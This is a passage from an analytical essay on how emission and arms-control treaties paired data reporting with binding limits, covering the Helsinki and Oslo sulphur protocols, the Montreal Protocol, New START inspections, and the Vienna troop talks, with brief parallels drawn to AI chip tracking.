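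The evidence that persuaded the most important opponent came mainly from national forest research, and some of it was wrong. Grennfelt and colleagues call the alarms "often exaggerated". Germany spent about 250 million marks on some 660 research projects between 1982 and 1988, and the researchers attributed the forest damage to many causes, of which air pollution was only one.

In March 1984 West Germany joined the Nordic countries, France, Canada, Austria and Switzerland in a "30 percent club". That September governments signed a protocol that made them share the cost of EMEP. Until then, according to the *Protocol dealing with Long-Term Financing* (1984), EMEP had relied on UN money and voluntary contributions. Ten months later, in Helsinki, governments signed the first limit. The United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1987) required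 each party to cut its sulphur emissions "or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. Each party also had to report its emissions every year and explain how it had calculated them. The option of cutting only the sulphur that crossed the border depended on EMEP, because a country cannot measure that amount at its own chimneys.

Britain stayed out, partly because the 1980 baseline gave it no credit for the cuts it had made in the previous decade. In July 1985 the minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that Britain aimed to reduce emissions to 30 percent below the 1980 level by the end of the 1990s, several years after the Helsinki deadline. He added that this would be 47 percent below the 1970 peak (Hansard, 1985).

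### Did the Helsinki Protocol reduce emissions?

The parties complied almost perfectly, but the target was easy for many of them, which Downs and colleagues would call shallow cooperation. *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities*, a student paper by Forster (2010), cites a count by legal scholars that ten countries had already passed the target by 1985, when the protocol was signed, and thirteen by 1987, when it took effect.

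Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the protocol itself reduced emissions, using data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. The main difficulty is that governments choose whether to ratify. Suppose one country's emissions are already falling by 5 percent a year because it is replacing coal with nuclear power, while another's are flat. The first ratifies because the target costs it nothing extra, and the second doesn't. If we simply compared the two, we would attribute to the protocol a cut of 5 percent a year that would have happened anyway. Ringquist and Kostadinova criticised earlier studies for ignoring this problem, and allowed for self-selection and other influences on emissions when estimating the protocol's effect. They found that the countries that ratified had cut their emissions significantly,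 but that the protocol had "no discernible effect".

With only 19 countries, a test can miss a moderate effect. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, used 30 countries and data back to 1960, and estimated that the protocol had lowered emissions by about 3 percent a year. To test whether chance could explain this, they invented 1,000 placebo protocols and randomly assigned countries to them. The real estimate differed clearly from the placebo estimates under some methods of random assignment but not others, and they concluded that whether the protocol had lowered emissions remained an open question.

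*Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018) reports the most favourable result. Isaksen compared each country that ratified with a "synthetic" country, a weighted mixture of countries that did not ratify, chosen to roughly match its emissions path before 1980. Five years later, the ratifying countries' emissions were 23 percent below those of their synthetic counterparts, and after ten years they were 22 percent below, so the whole gap had opened by about the time governments signed the protocol. When Isaksen started the comparison in 1987 instead, the effect was small and statistically insignificant.

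Isaksen interprets the early gap as the result of governments anticipating a limit. The Geneva convention had made sulphur the first target, and a government that expected 1980 to become the baseline could start cutting at once without losing credit for it. If this is right, it is good evidence for starting with a framework, because emissions fell before the parties had a binding limit. But Isaksen also mentions that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more inclined to ratify. The timing is not enough to tell which interpretation is right, and Isaksen had to leave out Germany because reunification had disrupted its figures. On either interpretation, the binding limit itself seems to have had little additional effect.

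### Targets from a shared model

EMEP's data contributed more to the next sulphur protocol, which governments signed in Oslo in 1994. In 1988 they had decided to base new limits on *critical loads*, the amount of deposition that an ecosystem can take without observable harm. Each country mapped its own critical loads. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, had a computer model that could then search for the cheapest set of national cuts that would bring deposition closer to those loads.

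The two imaginary countries show why such a calculation leads to unequal targets. Suppose Downwind's soils can take 25 thousand tonnes of sulphur a year but receive 40 thousand. Cutting a tonne costs $500 in Upwind and $1,500 in Downwind, which has already made its cheap cuts. If both countries cut by the same percentage, each must cut 37.5 percent, at a total cost of $30 million. If only Upwind cuts, it must cut 50 percent, but the total cost is $25 million.

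The Oslo targets varied widely by country, unlike Helsinki's flat 30 percent cut. Patt notes in *Transboundary air pollution* that Germany promised to cut its emissions by 87 percent and Greece by 4 percent. Negotiators would have struggled to justify such a difference without shared inventories, wind models and maps. It is less clear that the model made the cuts any deeper. Germany had announced a cut of 84 percent by 2000 several months before the signing. Isaksen also cites a study that found the Oslo targets very close to what each country would have done out of pure self-interest.

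### How to count ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of this in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In the talks before the Vienna Convention, the United States and its allies proposed extending such controls to other countries, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity like the one it already had. They could not agree, so the convention left controls out. But governments resolved to keep negotiating and to aim for a protocol by 1987, which gave the talks a deadline but did not create a trigger for controls.

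The Montreal negotiators had to choose something to count. Nobody can measure the CFCs leaking from millions of refrigerators, but governments can count what leaves a few factories and what passes through customs. The protocol therefore limits production and "consumption", which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, the rule for calculating these levels, a government multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its *ozone-depleting potential*, the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, and adds up the results for each group of chemicals:

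consumption = sum of (production + imports − exports) × ozone-depleting potential

An imaginary country might have had these figures for CFCs in 1986, in tonnes:

| Chemical | Production | Imports | Exports | Potential | Weighted consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1.0 | 8,000 |
| CFC-113 | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 3,200 |
| CFC-115 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0.6 | 300 |
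| Total | | | | | 11,500 |

The 1986 total is the baseline. Under the original schedule, the country could consume no more than 11,500 weighted tonnes a year from mid-1989, 9,200 from 1993 and 5,750 from 1998. It could choose which CFCs to cut but could not trade them against halons, the chemicals in some fire extinguishers, because halons formed a separate group. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply.

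The Montreal Protocol measured its CFC limit against 1986 levels. Governments signed it in September 1987, so nobody could raise the baseline by making more CFCs once the limit was certain, although there was an exception for factories already under construction. Each new member had three months to report its 1986 figures or its best estimates. The treaty that set the limit therefore also required the national figures behind it. Those figures had not come from the Vienna Convention, which did not take effect until 1988. Many members were slow to report, but the cuts did not wait for them.

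### What brought about the Montreal limits

In May 1985, two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station fell steeply every spring. They had measured it there since the 1950s, long before any treaty required it. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public and probably made governments more willing to act. But scientists did not yet know its cause, and the Montreal negotiators largely left it out of their case for a limit. Strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs caused the hole arrived shortly after the Montreal Protocol was signed. The hole therefore does more to explain why governments agreed in 1990 to phase CFCs out completely than why they agreed to the first limit.

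An international assessment in the mid-1980s gave governments common forecasts of ozone loss if CFC use kept growing, and modellers met in the spring of 1987 to compare their results. This shared research influenced the 1987 Montreal Protocol by narrowing the argument about the science and helping to settle which chemicals to include. The Vienna Convention had called for this kind of cooperation, though much of it would have gone on without a convention.

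Economic conditions were also unusually favourable. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, much as a few firms now make most advanced AI chips. The largest, the American company DuPont, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if the market would pay for them. American producers expected stricter rules at home and did not want European rivals to escape them. West Germany had a similar motive over sulphur, and Sprinz and Wahl describe how it pressed for European rules on power plants that would put the same burden on its trading partners. The American government estimated that the benefit of preventing skin cancers would far exceed the cost of the cuts, even if the United States acted alone. The United States was the largest consumer of CFCs, and on these estimates it hardly faced a prisoner's dilemma.

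Smaller countries could still have stayed out and taken over the trade. The protocol discouraged this by banning imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members and providing for later restrictions on products that contained them. From 1993, a member could also no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption. If the imaginary country had cut its consumption to exactly 9,200 tonnes, but 1,000 tonnes of the CFC-11 it exported went to a non-member, its official consumption would have been 10,200 tonnes, above the limit. A country outside the treaty could therefore expect to lose customers and suppliers in member countries.

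## New START: data exchange inside a binding limit

In the climate and air pollution talks, governments began with data because they could not yet agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union began with a limit on their long-range nuclear weapons, agreed in 1972, and did not sign a treaty requiring full and regular reports on those weapons until almost two decades later. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, combined three binding limits with one of the most detailed reporting systems two rivals have ever run. The reporting stopped in 2023, though both governments said they were still respecting the limits.

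### Limits that satellites could check

The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, worked because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Silos take many months to build and stay in place. The agreement did not state how many silos each side had, but it forbade both sides to start new ones, so analysts only had to look for new construction. Each government also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. A freeze of this kind needs no baseline, which removes one of the main arguments for reporting first.

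SALT I was weak because it limited only things that satellites could see. A photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. During the 1970s both sides replaced single warheads with clusters, and their warhead totals rose steeply while the number of launchers hardly changed.

SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979, dealt with this through a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile. The treaty also came with an agreed database in which each government stated the size of its own forces. Until then, Soviet diplomats had let the Americans supply the figures for both sides. According to a well-known account, when the chief Soviet negotiator handed over the numbers, he said that this repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The US Senate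 never ratified SALT II, but both sides broadly kept to its limits for several years.

Full declarations came with the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range land-based missiles. Each government listed every banned missile and its location, then let inspectors check the list and watch the missiles being destroyed. START I, the strategic arms reduction treaty of 1991, extended this openness to long-range forces. Its notification rules, in the State Department's *Notification Protocol*, gave each side five days to report any change in its figures. START I still did not count individual warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty assigned a set number of warheads to each launcher, so a count of launchers gave an upper limit on warheads but not necessarily the real total.

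The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a ceiling of 2,200 warheads but let each side use its own method of counting them. Liang and Kimball (2026) note in *New START on the Brink* that it included no new verification. The two governments could rely on START I's inspections until that treaty expired in December 2009. The following June, the commander of American nuclear forces, General Kevin Chilton, told Congress that without a new treaty, Russia would face no constraint and the United States would have no insight into what Russia was doing.

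### Three ceilings and a disputed unit

New START took effect in February 2011 and gave the parties seven years to get below three ceilings. Both did so on time. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* gives Russia's totals for March 2022, a year before the reporting stopped:

| What the treaty counted | Ceiling | Russia, 1 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber | 1,550 | 1,474 |
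| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 526 |
| Missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 761 |

A missile is "deployed" when it sits in a launcher, which may be a silo, a truck or a tube on a submarine. The negotiators originally planned only the first two ceilings. They added the ceiling of 800 because a country with hundreds of empty launchers could quickly fill them and break out of the treaty.

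For missiles, New START replaced START I's assigned numbers with the number of warheads actually on each missile. That method fails for bombers. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on board its bombers on an ordinary day, so an honest count would have been zero, although the weapons are in storage nearby. The negotiators settled on one warhead per bomber. Suppose that an imaginary country has 1,500 missile warheads and 50 bombers, each able to carry 16 weapons:

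| Rule for bombers | Missile warheads | Bomber warheads | Total | Compared with 1,550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count what is on board | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 | 50 below |
| Count one per bomber | 1,500 | 50 | 1,550 | At the ceiling |
| Count a full load | 1,500 | 800 | 2,300 | 750 above |

Depending on the counting rule, the same forces are within the limit, exactly at it, or nearly 50 percent above it. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* defends the low count for bombers by arguing that they fly too slowly for a surprise first strike and so make a crisis less dangerous. This is reasonable, but it is a judgment about which weapons the parties should worry about most, which measurement cannot settle. The analysis also describes a "warhead" under the treaty as a unit of account rather than a physical item.

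The rule, which the two governments negotiated at the same time as the ceiling, also makes the treaty's cut look larger than it was. The ceiling of 1,550 is about 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's 2,200. But under the Moscow Treaty the United States had counted weapons stored at its bomber bases, so the new rule let it lower its official total somewhat without retiring any weapons.

### One missile, from the factory to the inspection

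Within 45 days of signing New START, before it took effect, the parties exchanged diagrams of the sites that inspectors could visit. Within 45 days of its taking effect, they exchanged full data on their forces, base by base, and then updated all of it every six months. Each missile and bomber also had a *unique identifier*, a number that its owner could never change or reuse. START I had required such numbers only for mobile missiles. Some proposals for tracking AI chips would use serial numbers in much the same way.

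An imaginary Russian missile, number A-101, shows how the parts fitted together.

1. At least 48 hours before A-101 leaves the factory, Russia tells the United States its type, its number and the factory's location. The United States can then have a satellite watching.

2. A-101 travels to its base, which may take no more than 30 days, and Russia reports the move within five days.

3. Soldiers lower it into a silo. A-101 is now deployed, and Russia again has five days to say so. It counts as one towards the 700. The silo was already one of the 800. If A-101 carries three warheads, these enter the total in the next six-monthly update, since warhead numbers were exempt from the five-day rule.

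4. American inspectors announce that they are coming, at least 32 hours before they land, but do not say which base they want to see. They name it within four hours of arriving. Russia then has an hour to halt the movement of missiles and any work on their warheads, and 24 hours to get the team to the base.

5. At the base, Russian officers hand over a list of how many warheads each deployed missile there carries. Only then do the inspectors choose a missile. If they choose A-101, its front section comes into view with covers over the warheads, and they count the shapes under the covers.

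6. If Russia later fires A-101 in a test, it gives advance notice of the launch, and the missile drops out of the count.

A small sample is informative because the officers wrote the list before they could know which missile the inspectors would pick. Any mismatch between the list and that missile is evidence of a false declaration. If inspectors had no list and counted three warheads on one missile, they would learn very little about the rest. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) points out that the purpose is deterrence.

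The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts an extra warhead on 80 of them. One randomly chosen missile has a 20 percent chance of being one of the 80, and the chance that at least one of ten inspections finds a false entry is about

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

If the country cheats on only eight missiles, the chance of detection falls to 18 percent. The system would therefore probably have caught cheating large enough to matter militarily, but might well have missed a handful of extra warheads.

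Each side could make ten such visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and eight more to places such as storage depots, test ranges and sites where it wanted to confirm that the other had destroyed or converted weapons. Both used all 18 in 2011. By the spring of 2021 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*.

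The parties could also exchange *telemetry*, the data a missile broadcasts about its performance during a test flight, for an equal number of launches on each side, up to five a year. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, was supposed to meet at least twice a year to settle disputes. It could also revise technical procedures, for example to resolve an argument over a site diagram, without sending the treaty back to the Senate for ratification.

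### What the inspectors were not allowed to see

Many of the treaty's detailed rules address the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that monitoring will expose secrets a rival could use. Warheads could stay under covers as long as inspectors could count them. Only the host's staff could use a camera, and inspectors spoke to the base's personnel only through escorts. The parties could publish their overall totals, but they could share identifiers and exact coordinates with outsiders only if both agreed.

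Submarines spend long periods in shipyards, where inspectors might have learned a good deal about sensitive equipment. New START therefore kept shipyards closed to inspection, and its database listed a submarine under repair as being at its home base. The negotiators accepted this because satellites can generally track submarines in port.

### How the exchange broke down

In the spring of 2020 the two governments agreed to suspend inspections because of Covid-19, but they continued to exchange data and notifications. In February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years. The treaty allowed only one such extension.

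Russia invaded Ukraine a year later, and the inspections never resumed. The United States said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors from June 2022. Russia sent none, and in August it refused an American inspection, according to the State Department (2023).

On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and he wanted British and French nuclear weapons included in arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. New START let either party withdraw on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. The United States then withheld its own data, notifications and telemetry and barred Russian inspectors, but it also said it would stay within the limits.

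Chayes and Chayes found that governments usually forgive a partner's missing reports as a technical lapse. The United States treated Russia's missing reports as a violation and withheld its own, but it did not add warheads. For nearly three years the two countries had a binding limit with almost none of the reporting the treaty required. Thomas Wright, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, called this a "zombie extension" and argued that the United States should not have observed the ceilings without demanding that inspections return (RFE/RL's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Treaty With Russia Expires* (2026)).

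In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the ceilings for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and in January 2026 he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires."

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty." *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that American and Russian representatives had discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, though only Moscow confirmed this. A week later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old ceilings as long as the United States did. American officials wanted a future agreement to cover China, whose arsenal is growing quickly, and Russia's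 shorter-range weapons, which New START had left out. China refused to take part, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first.

Very little has happened since. In August 2026 Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source as saying that Russia and the United States were holding no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

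### What the reports added to the satellites

Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, but not the warheads inside a missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its existing land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to those on its submarines. The United States could double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles and add perhaps 400 to 500 at sea. Loading them all would take months or years, but neither country would need many new launchers. Russia's arsenal could therefore look much the same in satellite images with 600 more warheads.

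The years after 2023 provide a rough test of how much the United States could learn without Russian reports. American intelligence could rule out a large violation but not a small one. In January 2025 the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, but said it had probably been close to the warhead ceiling for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* notes that the department could not confirm Russia's compliance with that ceiling for three years in a row, mainly because it had no inspections.

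Even this may overstate what satellites can do alone, because American analysts in 2024 could still draw on twelve years of Russian declarations and nine years of inspections. They had learned from these how many warheads each type of missile usually carried. That knowledge will become less useful as Russia replaces its missiles or changes how many warheads they carry.

Reports also help each side interpret its satellite images. A photograph of a moving missile looks the same whether the missile is going for repair or heading out in a crisis, and a notice can clarify which it is. Intelligence agencies also have spies and intercepted messages, so the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for arms control, probably goes too far in arguing that no other source could supply this context. But a government can act on a formal notice without wondering whether its source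 is reliable.

The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that inspectors will return soon. Its article describes an alternative in which the two countries would cooperate as each counted the other's launchers and bombers with its own or commercial satellites. This would restore much of the verification used under the SALT agreements, with far better cameras. As under SALT, though, each country would largely have to trust the other about the number of warheads on each missile.

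### Would they have reported without the limits?

Some of the data exchange would have been useful even without ceilings. A general who knows how many missiles the other side has is less likely to plan for the wrong number, and Chilton valued the insight as well as the constraint. But most of the system would make little sense without the ceilings. The parties needed to define "deployed" and count a bomber as one warhead because they had ceilings of 700 and 1,550. Without those limits, Russia would have opened its bases to American inspectors in exchange only for access to American bases, with no promise that the United States would build less.

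The history fits this reasoning. The two governments agreed to detailed reporting only in treaties that also limited or banned weapons. When relations collapsed, they gave up the reports before the ceilings, and when Putin proposed to save part of New START, he chose the ceilings. Russia, at least, apparently found the ceilings easier to accept than the openness. Supporters of starting with reporting would expect nearly the opposite.

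The nuclear case shows that rivals can skip the reporting phase when they can already see enough of each other's activity, but not that limits should always come first. SALT I was possible because each side could see the other's launchers without permission. Governments that negotiated over troops in central Europe lacked that advantage, and outside observers cannot yet tell what a data centre is computing, so the nuclear case offers little help with either.

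A May 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a clear exception to the link between reports and limits. It required each country to tell the other in advance about every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including where the missile would take off and come down. The agreement set no limits, and although New START's rules referred to it, it was separate and did not depend on New START's ceilings. After suspending New START in 2023, Russia said it would keep sending these notices, and the United States did the same.

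Launch notices survive because they reveal almost nothing that the other side's warning satellites would not detect within minutes, and because both sides badly want to avoid mistaking a test for an attack. In 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but the message did not reach the radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. Giving notice of launches is therefore close to a pure coordination game. Declaring how many warheads each missile carries is different, since it may reveal a weakness or a violation.

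*Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* (Devyatkin, 2026) proposes building on such arrangements by restoring notices of nuclear force movements and exercises and adding transparency measures for novel weapons. These measures would lower the risk of an accident, and governments might well accept them before they accept another limit. But there is little evidence that notices lead to limits. The 1988 agreement came three years before START I, but START had already been under negotiation for years. India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement, and neither has accepted a limit on how many missiles it may build.

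## The central European troop talks: a dispute over numbers that blocked a treaty

Under New START, both governments exchanged data after accepting ceilings on their weapons. In the talks on troops in central Europe, Western governments instead wanted both sides to agree, before any withdrawals, on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had there. Diplomats from NATO and the Pact met in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 but never agreed on that number or signed a treaty.

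The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions covered the two Germanys, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Neither side entered them mainly to cut troops. Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, explains that the Nixon administration needed an argument against Senator Mike Mansfield, who wanted to bring American soldiers home from Europe whatever the Soviet Union did. Officials could reply that it was foolish to withdraw troops without getting Soviet withdrawals in return when negotiations might secure them. The Soviet Union took part because the West had made the talks a condition of joining a wider conference on European security, where Moscow hoped to win recognition of Europe's post-war borders.

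NATO proposed that each side cut its ground troops to about 700,000. The Pact proposed that both sides cut by the same percentage, about 17 percent in all. By the West's figures for 1973, the Pact had 925,000 ground troops in the area and NATO had 777,000, so equal percentage cuts would have reduced the Pact's lead from 148,000 to 123,000.

### Two counts of the same army

The Pact gave no figures of its own until June 1976. *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (Bowman, 1985) compares them with the Western estimates. The last row shows how many ground troops the Pact would have had to withdraw to reach 700,000.

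| Warsaw Pact forces in the area | Eastern figures | Western estimates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 805,000 | 962,000 | 157,000 |
| Air | 182,300 | 200,000 | 17,700 |
| Total | 987,300 | 1,162,000 | 174,700 |
| Ground cut needed | 105,000 | 262,000 | 157,000 |

NATO would have had to cut about 91,000 ground troops whichever side's figures were used. The Warsaw Pact would have had to cut about the same number under the East's figures, which showed the two armies already nearly equal in size, but almost three times as many under the West's.

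In June 1978 the Pact accepted the ceiling of 700,000, but only if the West accepted its figures. The starting figure mattered even with a fixed ceiling, because nobody could reliably count the soldiers who stayed. The West could watch troops leave and subtract them from an agreed starting figure. If the Pact really had 962,000 ground troops and withdrew 105,000, then 857,000 would remain, although the official total would be 700,000.

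### Whom each side counted

Brady thought that the two sides might simply be using different counting rules. The West counted everyone in an army uniform. The East counted everyone who did a job that normally belongs to ground forces. A conscript who wore a uniform but spent his service building roads might therefore appear in the Western total and not in the Eastern one. (Disputes over AI test scores can arise in a similar way, when two testers set up the same test differently.)

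The Western rule also had exceptions. The CIA (1973) left internal security troops out of its estimates for the talks, and a working paper by NATO (1977) excluded paramilitary forces. France had troops in West Germany but refused to let anyone count them as NATO's.

Different definitions probably explain only part of the gap. Bowman, citing a congressional report, attributes about 80,000 of the missing soldiers to Polish units that the Pact did not regard as active combat forces. But the Pact had not accounted for some 50,000 Soviet soldiers, the equivalent of more than four divisions.

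The Western total was uncertain. According to *MBFR Options* (Hill, 1983), a secret paper for the White House, American intelligence could not count soldiers directly. Analysts identified military units and then estimated how many men each contained. If they credited 20 divisions with 11,000 men each when the true number was 9,000, they would overstate the total by 40,000 even if they had identified every unit correctly. Jonathan Dean, a former head of the American delegation, suggested in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna* that the Soviet divisions in East Germany might have fewer men than Western intelligence believed.

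More detailed figures could have helped. In 1978 the two sides exchanged some, which showed that the gap was largest for Soviet and Polish forces. The West then asked for the numbers in each division. The East replied that the West was using the dispute to extract military information. The objection had some merit, because the number of men in a division indicates how soon it could fight. This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The White House paper said that inspections intrusive enough to count soldiers directly would probably be unacceptable to both sides.

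### Smaller cuts and later counting

Negotiators first tried to limit which forces they had to agree on numbers for. In December 1979 NATO proposed an initial withdrawal of 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet troops, which would require agreed figures only for American and Soviet forces. The Pact offered to withdraw 20,000 Soviet troops, and later proposed a three-year freeze based on the figures it had already supplied. The West could hardly accept the freeze, since it believed those figures were wrong.

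By 1983 West Germany and Britain were willing to postpone agreement on numbers until after the first withdrawals. The West German government was about to accept new American nuclear missiles and wanted to show that it was serious about arms control. The White House paper warned that once 13,000 American soldiers had gone home, it might be politically impossible to send them back, even if the two sides never agreed on how many Soviet troops remained.

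NATO took a similar but smaller risk in December 1985. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1985), Ronald Reagan announced that the West would no longer insist on agreed troop numbers before signing a treaty. The United States would withdraw 5,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 11,500. Both alliances would then promise not to add troops for three years, while inspectors checked how many remained. NATO asked for 30 inspections a year, permanent observation posts, and figures for units as small as a battalion.

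Dean had recommended something similar. Inspectors, rather than negotiators, would settle the dispute by choosing a few units and comparing the number of soldiers they found with the number declared. He welcomed NATO's offer, though he thought it demanded more inspections than necessary.

The Pact rejected the inspection demands in February 1986. It offered three or four observation posts, but it exempted the Soviet troops who rotated through the area every few months, and it would not specify the structure or location of its units. In a statement that May (Reagan Library, 1986), the White House complained that the Pact had gone back to ideas two or three years old.

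### Obstacle or pretext?

In a written answer in Hansard (1985), the British government called prior agreement on data "the principal stumbling block" in Vienna. Walter Schütze, in his history of the talks in Lellouche and Paolini's *Conventional forces and arms limitation in Europe* (1989), thought the argument over numbers was absurd because the number of soldiers in the area was always changing. In his view, it served "above all to cover up the deadlock". Lawrence Freedman, in *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions*, also treats the talks as an example of how negotiations can stagnate when governments begin them for political purposes without a clear basis for agreement.

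NATO stopped insisting on agreed figures in 1985, but no treaty followed. This supports Schütze, since a treaty should have followed if the numbers had been the only obstacle. The evidence is not conclusive, however, because NATO instead demanded inspections that would reveal much the same information. The Pact also wanted a specific limit on the West German army, which supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area, while NATO wanted to remain free to divide its total among its members.

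Both sides could also tolerate a deadlock. The White House paper warned that even a partial agreement would increase the pressure to cut Western defence budgets. But signs of progress could encourage Congress and European parliaments to maintain their forces until a treaty was ready. Using newly available archives, the historian Christoph Bluth found that the Pact wanted to keep its advantages while limiting West Germany's military power.

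The dispute was probably genuine, since a discrepancy of 157,000 soldiers was too large for NATO to ignore. But governments that badly wanted cuts would have tried inspections much sooner. The demand for an agreed starting number gave governments that did not want cuts a respectable reason to wait.

### Tanks instead of soldiers

New talks opened in Vienna in March 1989. They included France and covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. Twenty months later, 22 governments signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*, which limited five kinds of equipment. A separate agreement in 1992 dealt with soldiers.

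Equipment is easier to count than soldiers, because an inspector can count the tanks in a depot without asking who drives them or what else those people do. Limiting equipment was arguably also more useful, because an army needs tanks and artillery to launch a large surprise attack. Bowman had argued in 1985 that manpower was not the main source of instability. In the earlier talks, the Pact had wanted to include equipment, but NATO resisted limits on its own equipment, partly because the United States stored weapons in Europe for reinforcements who would arrive in a crisis.

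The parties still had to agree on what counted as a tank. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Offer May Speed Conventional Arms Pact*, the Soviet Union included small armoured scout cars and NATO did not. The Pact also counted 75-millimetre artillery, while NATO started at 105 millimetres. These differences were easier to settle than the dispute over troop numbers because negotiators could look up a vehicle's weight or measure a gun.

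The two sides still disagreed about troop totals in January 1989, when the Pact published figures that put its own forces at 3.6 million and NATO's at 3.7 million. NATO had estimated 3.1 million for the Pact and 2.2 million for itself. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* explains that the figures differed chiefly because the Pact included naval and air force personnel.

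The 1990 treaty gave both groups of countries the same ceilings. The table compares these with the equipment that each group declared, as reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS):

| Equipment | Ceiling for each group | Warsaw Pact, declared | NATO, declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
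| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

Under Kyoto, a country that overstated its baseline received a higher ceiling, whereas false figures could not change the ceiling under the 1990 treaty. If the Pact had hidden 3,000 of its tanks, its limit would still have been 20,000, and any extra tanks that inspectors found after the cuts would have been a violation. Parties that accept equal ceilings therefore do not need to agree on a baseline, provided that they can count what is left. In the earlier talks, both sides had accepted an equal ceiling by 1978, but they had no good way to count the soldiers who would remain.

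Governments exchanged their data in Vienna's Hofburg Palace on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the treaty. Within days American officials concluded that the Soviet figures were between 20,000 and 40,000 items too low. Soviet diplomats explained that their army had moved thousands of items, including some 8,000 tanks, to units and depots beyond the Urals, outside the treaty's area. It had also transferred equipment to naval units, which they said the treaty did not cover. The number of Soviet sites open to inspection had fallen from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

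This dispute threatened ratification, but the parties resolved it without renegotiating the ceilings. In June 1991 the Soviet government agreed to count the naval units' equipment towards its limits, and the treaty took effect the following year. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

### The changed politics after 1986

Limiting tanks in 1975 would probably not have been enough to produce a treaty. The 1990 cuts fell mainly on the Soviet Union, and the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* says this would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been close to its end. In February 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev said he was willing to consider removing each side's superiority in particular weapons. By the time the treaty was signed, revolutions had overthrown most of the governments that hosted Soviet troops. Bluth found that Soviet commanders thought the balance had shifted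 towards the West during the 1980s, which may also have given them a military reason to accept equal ceilings.

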